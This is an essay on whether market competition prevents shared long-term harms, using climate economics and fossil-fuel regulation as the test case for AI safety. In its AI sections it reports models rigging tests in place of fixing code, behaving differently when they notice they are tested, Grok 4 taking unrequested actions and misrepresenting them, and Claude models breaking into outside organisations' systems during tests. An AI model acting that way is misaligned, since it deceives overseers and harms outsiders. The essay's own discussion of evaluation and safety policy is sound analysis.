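# Does Free-Market Competition Prevent Existential and Collective Harms? The Evidence of Climate Change and Fossil-Fuel Lobbying, and What It Implies for AI

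## What a market would have to do to prevent a shared, long-term harm

Free-market competition is rivalry among firms that choose their own products and prices and keep the profits. It has a good record of making products cheaper and better, and often safer for the buyer. Economists have argued, mostly about pollution, over whether it also protects people from harms that affect everyone, arrive decades later or can't be reversed. Climate change provides the longest record of evidence on this question. The same dispute is now part of the policy debate on artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies compete to build systems that some researchers consider a danger to humanity. One side argues that firms will address such dangers voluntarily because they have customers, reputations and capital to lose. The other argues that no single firm has enough reason to do so, and that only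 a rule binding all of them will work.

### Basic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. A coal-fired power station sells electricity to its customers, but its carbon dioxide (CO2) also warms the climate for people who bought none of that electricity. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can limit its benefits to the people who helped to protect it.

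Public goods tend to create a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Suppose ten factories share a lake, and a filter costs its owner 3 but gives each of the ten factories a benefit of 1 in cleaner water. If all ten install a filter, each comes out 7 ahead. A factory loses 2 if it is the only one to install a filter, and gains 9 if it is the only one that doesn't. Each owner is 2 better off without a filter, whatever the others do. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding, and it can keep the lake dirty even if no owner is ignorant or malicious.

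Existential harm means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid impact would qualify, but a war or plague that killed hundreds of millions would not if civilisation recovered.

### Three meanings of competition

People who argue about competition and safety use the word "competition" in at least three ways. Often they mean rivalry for customers, in which firms try to offer a better or cheaper product. This rivalry works through buyers' choices, so it bears most directly on harms that buyers notice and care about. Sometimes they mean rivalry to be first. A drug company that patents a molecule a month before its rival may take the whole market, so the prize depends more on the date than on the quality of the work. Every delay then puts a firm at a disadvantage, including a delay for safety checks. And sometimes people use "free competition"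 to mean only the absence of regulation.

Markets can be competitive and heavily regulated, or neither. Airlines compete hard on fares under some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, while a monopolist can operate without any rules. So even if there is evidence that competing for customers makes cars or toasters safer, we can't infer much from it about whether other kinds of contest improve safety, or whether governments should stay out.

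Oil companies compete mainly on cost, since one barrel of crude is much like another. AI developers compete for subscribers and race to build the most capable system, and in the United States they have done both under light federal rules. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the attitude of most federal policymakers as "let it rip".

### The two cases

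Burning coal, oil and gas releases CO2, which stays in the atmosphere and traps heat. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), which summarises an annual international count, projects that fossil fuels will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, up from about 9 billion in 1960. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, though the margin of error includes a small rise. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, attributes part of the drop to an energy shock from the Iran conflict. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion the year before. Total emissions rose by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year over the decade before it.

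*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, relative to 1850–1900, and is increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that pace it would pass 1.5°C, the threshold in the 2015 Paris Agreement, around 2030. The temperature of a single year also reflects natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, so one year can exceed 1.5°C before human-caused warming does. January to September 2026 averaged 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level, and the European Union's Copernicus climate service considers it all but certain that the full year will exceed 1.5°C, according to The Business Times' *2026 set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026). The UN Environment Programme projects that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies, or 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts,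 according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, expects harmful effects for hundreds and potentially thousands of years, well beyond the lifetimes of today's decision-makers (*Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance*, 2026).

The AI case is newer, and more of it is forecast. It concerns general-purpose AI, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. They sell subscriptions to chat assistants and coding tools, and they charge other businesses to build on their models. The report groups the risks into three categories. Malicious use includes cyberattacks,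 fraud and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction. Systemic risks include damage to labour markets and human autonomy. Some of these harms have already occurred, while others remain conjectural but could be severe. The worst possible harms would, like other externalities, fall on people outside the transaction. For example, a pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people who had never paid for the model.

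### Whether climate change is existential

Climate change is not an existential threat on the central projections. Warming of 2.6°C to 2.8°C would do great harm to people and raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, coral reefs and ocean circulation, but it does not imply human extinction. The case for calling climate change existential rests on the presumably small chance that warming or its consequences go far beyond those projections.

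The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument for taking the chance of catastrophic warming seriously. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he pooled 22 studies of how much the planet eventually warms when CO2 doubles, and added an allowance for greenhouse gases released by thawing ground. He estimated that if governments tightened policy only gradually, there was a roughly 5% chance that warming would exceed 10°C within about two centuries, and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they are now only of historical interest, but the reasoning behind them has held up better. Experience can't tell us the precise odds of unprecedented events, so a forecast that reflects this uncertainty has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks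 only slowly as the outcomes get worse.

*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) uses a simple two-period model of the social cost of carbon, which is the amount a society should be willing to pay now to avoid a little more CO2. In the model, a small cut in emissions raises future consumption, C, by the same percentage in every possible future. The value of the cut is then proportional to the average of C^(1−η) across those futures, where η measures people's aversion to risk. When η is greater than 1, C^(1−η) grows as C shrinks, so the poorest futures carry the most weight.

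An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. If η is 2 and normal future consumption is 1, a one-in-1,000 chance of a collapse to 1% of normal consumption adds 0.1 to an average of about 1, which makes the emissions cut worth about a tenth more. A one-in-10,000 chance of a collapse to 0.01% of normal adds 1 and doubles the cut's value, so the deeper collapse adds ten times as much despite being ten times less likely. If the tail is fat and the calculation includes ever deeper collapses, the value of cutting emissions becomes infinite. Weitzman named this result the "dismal theorem". He called it absurd, since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid a tonne of CO2, but kept it as a cautionary tale. Cutting emissions is partly insurance, and an analysis of only the likely outcomes may leave out most of that insurance's value.

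Economists have disputed how far this argument applies. In a draft reply, Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman conceded that the formula may break down near zero consumption, and that the worst outcomes may be so far off that discounting greatly reduces their weight. A critic writing for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Weitzman treated all scenarios as equally likely and assumed that governments would do nothing, and adds that impact studies do not support a catastrophe within this century. That last objection doesn't address much of Weitzman's argument, which looked two centuries ahead and concerned outcomes that nobody could rule out. The critic nevertheless agrees with Weitzman about the kind of problem involved, describing the underlying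 task as supplying a global public good through worldwide coordination.

The argument may prove too much, since one can imagine almost any activity leading to disaster. Weitzman answered by asking how tightly existing knowledge limits the possible harm. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the odds of a giant asteroid strike very low, whereas nobody has observed how a planet responds to this much greenhouse gas added this quickly. His 2009 list of comparable catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", which he ranked below climate change, though he admitted the ranking might rest on little more than raw intuition. The essay in Resources applies his reasoning to AI, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies guardrails and that the danger may be years away, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away.

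A lower chance of global catastrophe benefits everyone alive and everyone born later, but a firm that pays to lower it collects almost none of that value. Weitzman's argument therefore gives a society a strong reason to buy this insurance, but gives an individual company hardly any.

Climate change can test a claim about existential harm without being an existential harm itself. Markets struggle to prevent damage that falls on outsiders, arrives late and is hard to repair, and warming does all of this well short of extinction. In some ways warming is the easier test, because it gives decades of warning and its victims survive to sue, vote and change suppliers, while extinction would leave nobody to sue or try again. If competition fails to contain the milder harm, we should expect it to do less against the worse one. One weakness in this inference is that a catastrophe that killed everyone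 would also kill the executives and shareholders of the firm that caused it, which gives them a personal motive for care that an oil executive who would be dead by 2100 never had. How much that motive achieves depends on whether each of them believes in the danger, and on whether holding back would avert it or only let a rival cause it first.

### Four tests

Competition can prevent a shared, long-term harm only if causing it damages the firm's own finances or prospects. Customers might leave, insurers might raise their premiums, or courts might impose liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Without such consequences, the firm would be paying for prevention that mainly benefits other people.

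Restraint must then survive competition. A firm that spends money or time on prevention has to keep its customers, staff and funding while rivals spend nothing on it. Sincere and well-informed managers are not enough, because if their firm behaves well but loses market share, less careful rivals gain it. AI developers compete to get ahead of one another as well as on price, and economists have modelled this as a race in which developers trade safety for speed.

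If firms that restrain themselves lose out to competitors, it must be possible to adopt a rule that binds every competitor at once, such as a limit, price or standard. The usual example is a carbon price, a charge per tonne of CO2 that a government imposes through a tax or tradable permits. Markets affect whether governments adopt such rules, because the firms that a rule would bind also take part in deciding whether there will be one, and they can use their profits to pay for lobbying, as the fossil-fuel industry has done. An industry might also ask for a rule so that its more careful members stop losing ground.

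Finally, a market would have to do all this in time. CSIRO puts the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2, less than four years of emissions at the present rate. The Mail & Guardian reported that every five years at current levels adds about 200 billion tonnes and raises peak warming by around 0.1°C, and that getting back to 1.5°C would mean removing some 320 billion tonnes from the air over the century, which the UN Environment Programme is not sure is possible. A late remedy may still be worth having, but it no longer prevents the harm. Acting quickly also has risks. Weitzman pointed out that heavy investment in clean technology could turn out to be an expensive and partly unnecessary commitment. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for AI, where acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive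 evidence can leave society exposed.

One success would not show that competition *reliably* prevents such harms, because it may have depended on a cheap substitute or a lucky invention that the next case will lack. Suppose competition works nine times in ten and the world faces five independent dangers of this kind. The chance of avoiding all five is about 59%. A 90% success rate would be excellent for most products, because firms and buyers can learn from failures and try again, but a single failure to prevent an irreversible harm does permanent damage. Climate change is also only one case. If competition failed to prevent it, that would be strong evidence against reliable prevention, but it would leave open whether competition prevents some shared harms under conditions that someone can specify.

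## Harms that competition does reduce, and the conditions it needs

Losing customers is the most direct financial penalty for a company that causes harm. Suppose a company sells 100,000 toasters a year at a profit of $20 each, and could save $1 per toaster by leaving out a fuse that prevents fires. Without the fuse, a few toasters catch fire. The owners find out who made them, and they and everyone who hears about the fires buy another brand. If the company loses more than about 5,000 buyers, leaving out the fuse costs more than it saves. A manager who expects this will keep the fuse, so the threat of losing customers can prevent most of the fires.

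Buyers can abandon an unsafe product only if another company sells an alternative, which is why defenders of markets regard competition itself as a safety mechanism. Rivals also have a reason to publicise one another's failings and to advertise the safety of their own products, as carmakers do with crash-test ratings.

### The case for competition

The broader case for competition starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued that useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each familiar with a particular workshop, field or customer. No central planner could collect it all, but prices let people act on it anyway. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though few of them know why. A supporter of this view would expect competition to improve safety in a similar way,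 because nurses, mechanics and programmers discover hazards that no regulator has heard of, and firms competing for their business have a reason to respond quickly.

Prices leave out externalities, however, as Hayek accepted. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he listed deforestation and factory smoke among the harms that prices don't handle, and wrote that society needs some substitute for the price mechanism in such cases.

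Free-market environmentalists would fill this gap with property rights. *Free Market Environmentalism* (1991), by Terry Anderson and Donald Leal, traces much pollution and overuse to resources that nobody owns. An angling club that owns the fishing rights on a river can sue a factory that poisons it, and its members will pay to keep the water clean because they enjoy it. For this to work, the rights must be clear, enforceable and transferable. One club and one factory on a river can meet those requirements. In the atmosphere, however, billions of people would hold claims against millions of emitters, and the CO2 from every chimney mixes, so no owner could show whose gas did the damage. Supporters reply that technology keeps making property easier to mark out, as barbed wire did on the American plains. Satellites can locate large sources of emissions, but locating them doesn't give anyone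 the right to refuse the gas. A government could issue tradable emission permits, but it would then be imposing a common rule.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the argument most relevant to new technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He held that nobody knows in advance which measures will make people safer, so a society has to try things and correct its errors. He generally preferred resilience (the capacity to absorb shocks and recover) to anticipation (trying to prevent harm). A society that bans a technology because it might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger. He added that growing wealth makes people safer because it pays for hospitals, solid buildings and emergency services. In 2010 an earthquake in Chile killed about 500 people, while a much weaker one in Haiti, a far poorer country, killed more than 100,000.

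This is a serious objection to rules that slow economic growth for little benefit. But trial and error also requires trials small enough to learn from. A bad batch of medicine harms one company's patients, and other companies can avoid the mistake. There is only one atmosphere, and the full effects of warming it will arrive long after everyone has taken part in the trial. Wildavsky acknowledged that anticipation is the better strategy when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it, as is true of much of climate change.

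### Safety spending by firms that use AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects spending on AI safety. In the model, one provider sells several competing businesses access to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The businesses might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training to make such errors rarer.

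The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Prices adjust until customers buy everything on offer (Cournot competition). Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards, so that everyone takes account of what the others will do later.

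An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β. Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The cost of errors rises with b, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces errors. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own. Each extra batch of data helps less than the last, so an agency stops collecting when the next batch would cost more than it earns.

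Competition makes that next batch more profitable. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it expands and takes business from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the customers have only moved between agencies. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, an agency's gain from cutting its costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is also 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, each agency's chatbot has nearly twice as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

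More competition doesn't always increase safety, though, because extra competitors also shrink each agency's sales and profits, so it has less to gain from reducing errors. In the same example, going from two agencies to five widens the gap between actual safety and the level that would maximise industry profit, but cuts the safety data behind each chatbot by about a fifth. That profit-maximising level is also a poor guide to whether the public is safe enough, because an industry can maximise its profits while others suffer a lot of harm.

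The provider has weaker incentives than the agencies because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but its fees recover only part of that value. Suppose the agencies pay flat subscriptions, the provider captures half the gains from each bargain, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies also do some training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would be better off paying jointly for more, but each bargains alone, so they don't. Even firms that all want a safer product can face a collective-action problem. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which competition between them lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. Frontier developers are providers in this sense, so the encouraging result about competition applies mainly to their business customers.

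Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The mathematics depends on this limit because it assumes that accidents grow steadily with use, that their cost is small relative to the business, and that the agency pays something for each one. An engineered pandemic wouldn't fit any of these assumptions. Tsoy also derives the result mathematically and doesn't measure what firms spend.

### Whether AI companies have raced towards alignment

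Will Rinehart defends the frontier developers more directly in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that the pressure to release models quickly, which critics fear leads companies to skimp on testing, has rewarded better alignment. Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Rinehart relies on Wildavsky's argument that every correction adds to a stock of knowledge and makes the next correction easier.

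Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, a free testing tool that the developer Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor AI places the tested model in a simulated situation, such as a job at a company whose files reveal wrongdoing, and a judge AI scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other faults. The first results, in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for safest, though the researchers cautioned that the test was not a definitive benchmark.

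The next round supports Rinehart's description of 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors to run 181 scenarios and had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per model. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Earlier generations had helped much more often with making dangerous drugs or planning terrorist attacks. Rinehart names Elon Musk's company xAI as an exception, and its model Grok 4 did stand out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

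These scores are useful for ranking models, but they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. Making the scenarios more realistic led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models remarked on being tested, but some still noticed. Anthropic was also grading its own products against its rivals'. Using judges from other companies reduces the risk of bias, and Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral.

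It is harder to show that competition caused the improvement. For some faults it probably helped. Programmers want a coding assistant that fixes the program instead of rigging the tests, and *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Anthropic's head of alignment, Jan Leike, that Rinehart cites, mentions this fault in a model from early 2025. Customers put less pressure on companies to fix a model that helps terrorists, because the customer in that case is a terrorist who wants the help. Companies may train models to refuse such requests because of the law, their reputation with everyone else, or their staff's convictions. Some customers also did not punish xAI for falling behind. The US Defense Department awarded it a contract in July 2025, the same month in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

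Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable. Leike also cautions that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can understand what the models produce. Better-behaved models may not be less dangerous. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as large.

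The record since then has been uneven. In July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its internal audit. In September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a slight regression from Opus 5 and raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Claude models also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, harming people who were not Anthropic's customers. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it found after these break-ins.

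### Volkswagen and Boeing

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps companies compete, because it gets attractive products to market sooner and more cheaply. It uses two examples from older industries to dispute the expectation that careless companies will eventually lose out.

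From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Buyers got a lively, fuel-efficient car, while most of the harm fell on the people who breathed the exhaust. Drivers couldn't see the extra pollution and had little reason to look for it. University researchers found it by testing cars on the road, and regulators then forced the company to admit what it had done. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros, mostly in fines, settlements and repairs. Customers kept buying its cars, and in 2016 the company sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in the world.

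Regulators rather than customers grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and only after its second crash. Boeing had decided in 2011 to update its old 737 rather than design a new aircraft, because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient rival. The new version had flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, management had known about the flaws and downplayed them. Customer pressure should have worked better in this case, because the victims included the airlines' own passengers and everyone knew who had built the aircraft. But airlines that wanted to switch had only one other large supplier, whose order book was full for years.

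According to the supplement, neither company is obviously less competitive for having cut corners. That seems fair for Volkswagen but understates the damage to Boeing, which delivered fewer aircraft than Airbus every year from 2019 to 2025. Boeing's losses gave it and other manufacturers a strong reason to avoid a repeat, and engineers corrected the software before the aircraft returned to service, but only after 346 people had died. Aviation could survive the failure and learn from it, as Wildavsky's argument requires, because the crashes destroyed two aircraft and left the rest of the industry intact.

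### Four conditions

Customers can discipline a seller only if the harm falls on them, or on someone whose injury will change what they buy. They must notice the harm before they have made many more purchases, and they must be able to trace it to a particular seller. The harm must also recur on a scale that people can survive, so that buyers and firms can learn from the early cases and prevent later ones. The harm from Volkswagen's exhaust did not meet the first two conditions. The table applies these conditions to warming and to three kinds of harm from AI.

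| Harm | Falls on the buyer | Visible in time | Traceable to a seller | Recurs at a survivable scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions | Only a tiny share | Slowly, over decades | Poorly, because the gas mixes | No, damage accumulates and much of it is permanent |
| Chatbot errors | Mostly | Often | Usually | Yes |
| AI-enabled attacks on third parties | No | The attack often is, the AI's role may not be | Sometimes | Yes for most cyberattacks, no for a severe pandemic |
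| Loss of control | Yes, along with everyone else | Perhaps, in minor early incidents | Probably, if records survive | Minor incidents yes, the worst cases no |

Among AI harms, chatbot errors are most like a faulty toaster. A law firm that files a brief citing cases a chatbot invented will learn of the error from the judge, and it can change supplier the same day. But customers don't object to every harmful quality. Some like a chatbot that flatters them, so they have little reason to cancel their subscriptions when it praises their bad ideas.

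When customers use a model to attack third parties, competition can even give the developer an incentive to allow the harm. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has a reason to keep paying for it. The hospital can sue, and an insurer may demand precautions, but a hospital that isn't a customer can't put pressure on the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

Loss of control is the hardest case to classify. Buyers would suffer from it too, so they seem to have a reason to choose the most careful developer. Small incidents might also warn them in time, if small-scale misbehavior is a reliable guide to which models could misbehave on a large scale. But free-riding weakens buyers' reason to choose carefully. A company that switches to a safer, less capable model gives up capability, while competitors that keep the more capable one get the same reduction in risk.

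## Why a firm that pays to prevent a shared harm loses to one that does not

A firm that reduces a shared harm, like a buyer who chooses a safer AI model, pays for a benefit that mostly goes to other people. If preventing a harm costs c and produces a total benefit b, and the firm receives a share s of that benefit, then society gains from prevention when b > c, but the firm gains only when s × b > c.

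The two conditions are nearly the same when s, the firm's share of the benefit, is close to 1. A brewery that draws water from its own well suffers most of the damage from polluting it, so it has good reason to keep the water clean. A firm that receives only a tenth of the benefit will pay for prevention only if the total benefit is more than ten times the cost, so it will forgo measures worth two or five times their cost.

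A firm's owners suffer only a tiny share, s, of the harm from its CO2 emissions. Suppose a tonne does $200 of harm and costs $50 to avoid. Avoiding it is worth four times the cost, but the owners gain only if they receive more than a quarter of the benefit. If the firm has a million owners, and each suffers an average share of the damage among the world's 8 billion people, s is 1/8,000 and the owners get back 2.5 cents of the $50 they spend. Even a country that suffered a tenth of the world's damage would get back only $20, so governments acting alone face the same problem.

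The $200 figure is in line with recent research. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) estimates the harm at $185 a tonne, with a range of $44 to $413. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) calculates $207 for a tonne emitted in 2025, discounting future harm by 2% a year. Competition can also help by making clean technology cheaper, which lowers c. If c falls below zero, firms will cut emissions just to save money.

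### A worked example

Consider a product that sells for $100 and earns its maker $5 in profit. Making it emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2, which does $80 of harm. The maker could avoid these emissions for $20, and the world would be $60 better off for each unit sold.

If one firm abates (cuts its emissions) on its own, its profit of $5 becomes a loss of $15. It could raise its price to $120, but its rivals would still charge $100. A customer who paid the extra $20 would prevent $80 of harm worldwide, but the average person's share of that benefit, including the customer's, would be about a millionth of a cent. Some people would pay on principle, and a small firm might survive by selling to them, but everyone else's purchases would pollute as before.

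Strong competition makes voluntary restraint harder. A monopolist earning $30 a unit could spend $20 of it on abatement and still make $10. It would have little more financial reason to abate than a competitive firm, but its managers could afford to follow their consciences. A firm earning $5 a unit would lose $15 a unit if it did the same, so it could not continue for long.

Now suppose a government charges every maker $200 per tonne. Polluting then costs a firm $80 a unit, and abating costs $20. Every firm would lose money at the old price, so the price rises to about $120, and competition keeps it from going much higher.

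| | Profit per unit if the firm pollutes | Profit per unit if the firm abates |
|---|---|---|
| No charge, price $100 | $5 | −$15 |
| $200 charge on everyone, price $120 | −$55 | $5 |

All the firms now cut their emissions, though their managers care no more about the climate than before. They keep their profit on each unit because customers pay the $20. Some customers will stop buying, so the industry may still shrink. The charge also has to apply to every competitor, because a foreign factory that didn't pay it could keep selling at $100 and take the market.

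### Taxes and permits

Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. The British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), compared what an investment earns for the investor with what it yields for society. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables in large towns and made people spend more on laundry and artificial light. A better contract between the factory and its customers wouldn't help, because the smoke harmed people who had no part in the contract. But the state could tax activities that harmed outsiders and subsidise those that helped them. Britain already taxed petrol and cars to pay for the roads that drivers wore out.

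If the tax equals the harm, a firm that can cut a tonne of emissions for less than $200 will do so. A firm that would have to spend $300 will pay the tax and keep emitting, which is the better outcome because the cut would cost more than the harm. The government doesn't need to know which firms can cut emissions cheaply, but it does need to set the tax high enough. Barrage and Nordhaus put the average carbon price worldwide at about $6 a tonne under the policies of the early 2020s. At that price, the maker in the example would pay $2.40 a unit and keep polluting.

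Tradable permits can achieve the same result. The government issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and firms buy and sell them. Suppose a permit's price is $100. A firm that can cut a tonne for $50 does so and sells its spare permit, gaining $50, while a firm that would have to spend $150 buys the permit and saves $50. Total emissions stay within the limit, and the cuts happen where they are cheapest. This works even if the government gives the permits away, because using one still means giving up the $100 it would sell for.

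A tax fixes the price of emissions but not the quantity, and permits do the reverse. Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixing the quantity is safer when damage rises steeply beyond some level, as it might near a climate tipping point.

### When bargaining can replace a tax

The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that people could sometimes solve such problems without a tax. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3 after other costs. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to give up the steer, so keeping it means turning down $3. Because the steer costs the rancher the same either way, the law changes who pays whom but not the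 size of the herd, as long as bargaining costs nothing.

The same could happen with the $100 product if one person suffered all $80 of the harm. That person could offer the maker $50 to abate, and each would come out $30 ahead. But CO2 harms billions of people. Coase noted that to strike a bargain, the parties must find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Doing this with 8 billion people would cost far more than the $60 at stake, even if none of them tried to free-ride. Coase thought regulation was more likely to be worthwhile when smoke affected large numbers of people.

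Coase's argument is still a useful check on the case for regulation. Governments make mistakes and respond to political pressure, and their rules cost money to run, so he saw no reason to assume that regulation was the answer whenever a market performed badly. Market failure is a reason to compare the alternatives, including doing nothing. In the example, a rule that cost more than $60 a unit to administer would do more harm than good.

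### Harm that arrives late

People who haven't been born can't bargain. Someone born in 2100 can't pay a factory to cut its emissions now, or refuse to buy from it.

Markets can still protect an asset's future condition when somebody owns the asset. A landowner may plant oaks that take a century to mature, because a buyer will pay more for land with half-grown trees on it. Pigou observed that tenant farmers near the end of a lease often exhausted the soil, and yields fell for years afterwards. An owner would be more careful, because poor soil lowers the price of the farm. But nobody owns the atmosphere, so no owner loses money today when its future condition gets worse.

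People who want to protect the future must decide how much to spend on it now. Economists convert future losses into today's money with a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $138 billion today at a rate of 2%, but only $7.6 billion at 5%. A company that expects its investments to earn 10% a year would spend no more than about $73 million to prevent that loss, even if it would bear the entire loss itself.

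The usual formula for society's discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where δ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η, which measured aversion to risk in Weitzman's model, here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, an extra dollar is worth more to us than to them.

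The best-known dispute over the rate began with the Stern Review, a 2006 report that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, the rate came to 1.4%, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. Nordhaus, whose model then used a rate of about 5.5%, called Stern's assumption extreme. The trillion-dollar loss is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

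Nordhaus's case depends on the return people could earn by investing the money elsewhere. If $100 billion earned 5% a year for a century, it would grow to about $13 trillion, so spending it now to avoid a $1 trillion loss a century from now would leave our descendants poorer. This is a good argument for choosing the better investment when both are available. But nobody has set up such a fund for the people whom warming will harm, and severe warming could damage the economy that the 5% return depends on.

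Stern's case is mainly ethical. Stern (2013), in *Economics and Politics*, found little justification for "discrimination by date of birth" and argued that his critics had paid too little attention to the size of the potential damage. Market interest rates partly reflect people's impatience about their own lives, and *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* notes that this impatience is not a legitimate reason to give future generations less weight. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) argues that an ethical tradition going back to David Hume allows people to care more about those closest to them, and that most of the public probably agrees. That seems a fair defence of parents who put their own children first, but it is less clear that it entitles anyone to harm strangers.

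Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low discount rate but stressed that nobody knows the right one. Uncertainty about the rate is a reason to give the distant future more weight. If 2% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the trillion-dollar loss is worth the average of $138 billion and $7.6 billion, or about $73 billion. A known rate of about 2.7% would give the same value, and that is well below the 3.5% midpoint of the two rates.

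Economists have since come closer to agreement, but they still differ. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) and found that more than three-quarters would accept a discount rate of 2%, though the rates they recommended ranged from 0 to 10%. The economist Richard Tol has collected 14,152 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, and *Meta-emulation* (2025) shows that the values of δ used in them still cluster around 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%.

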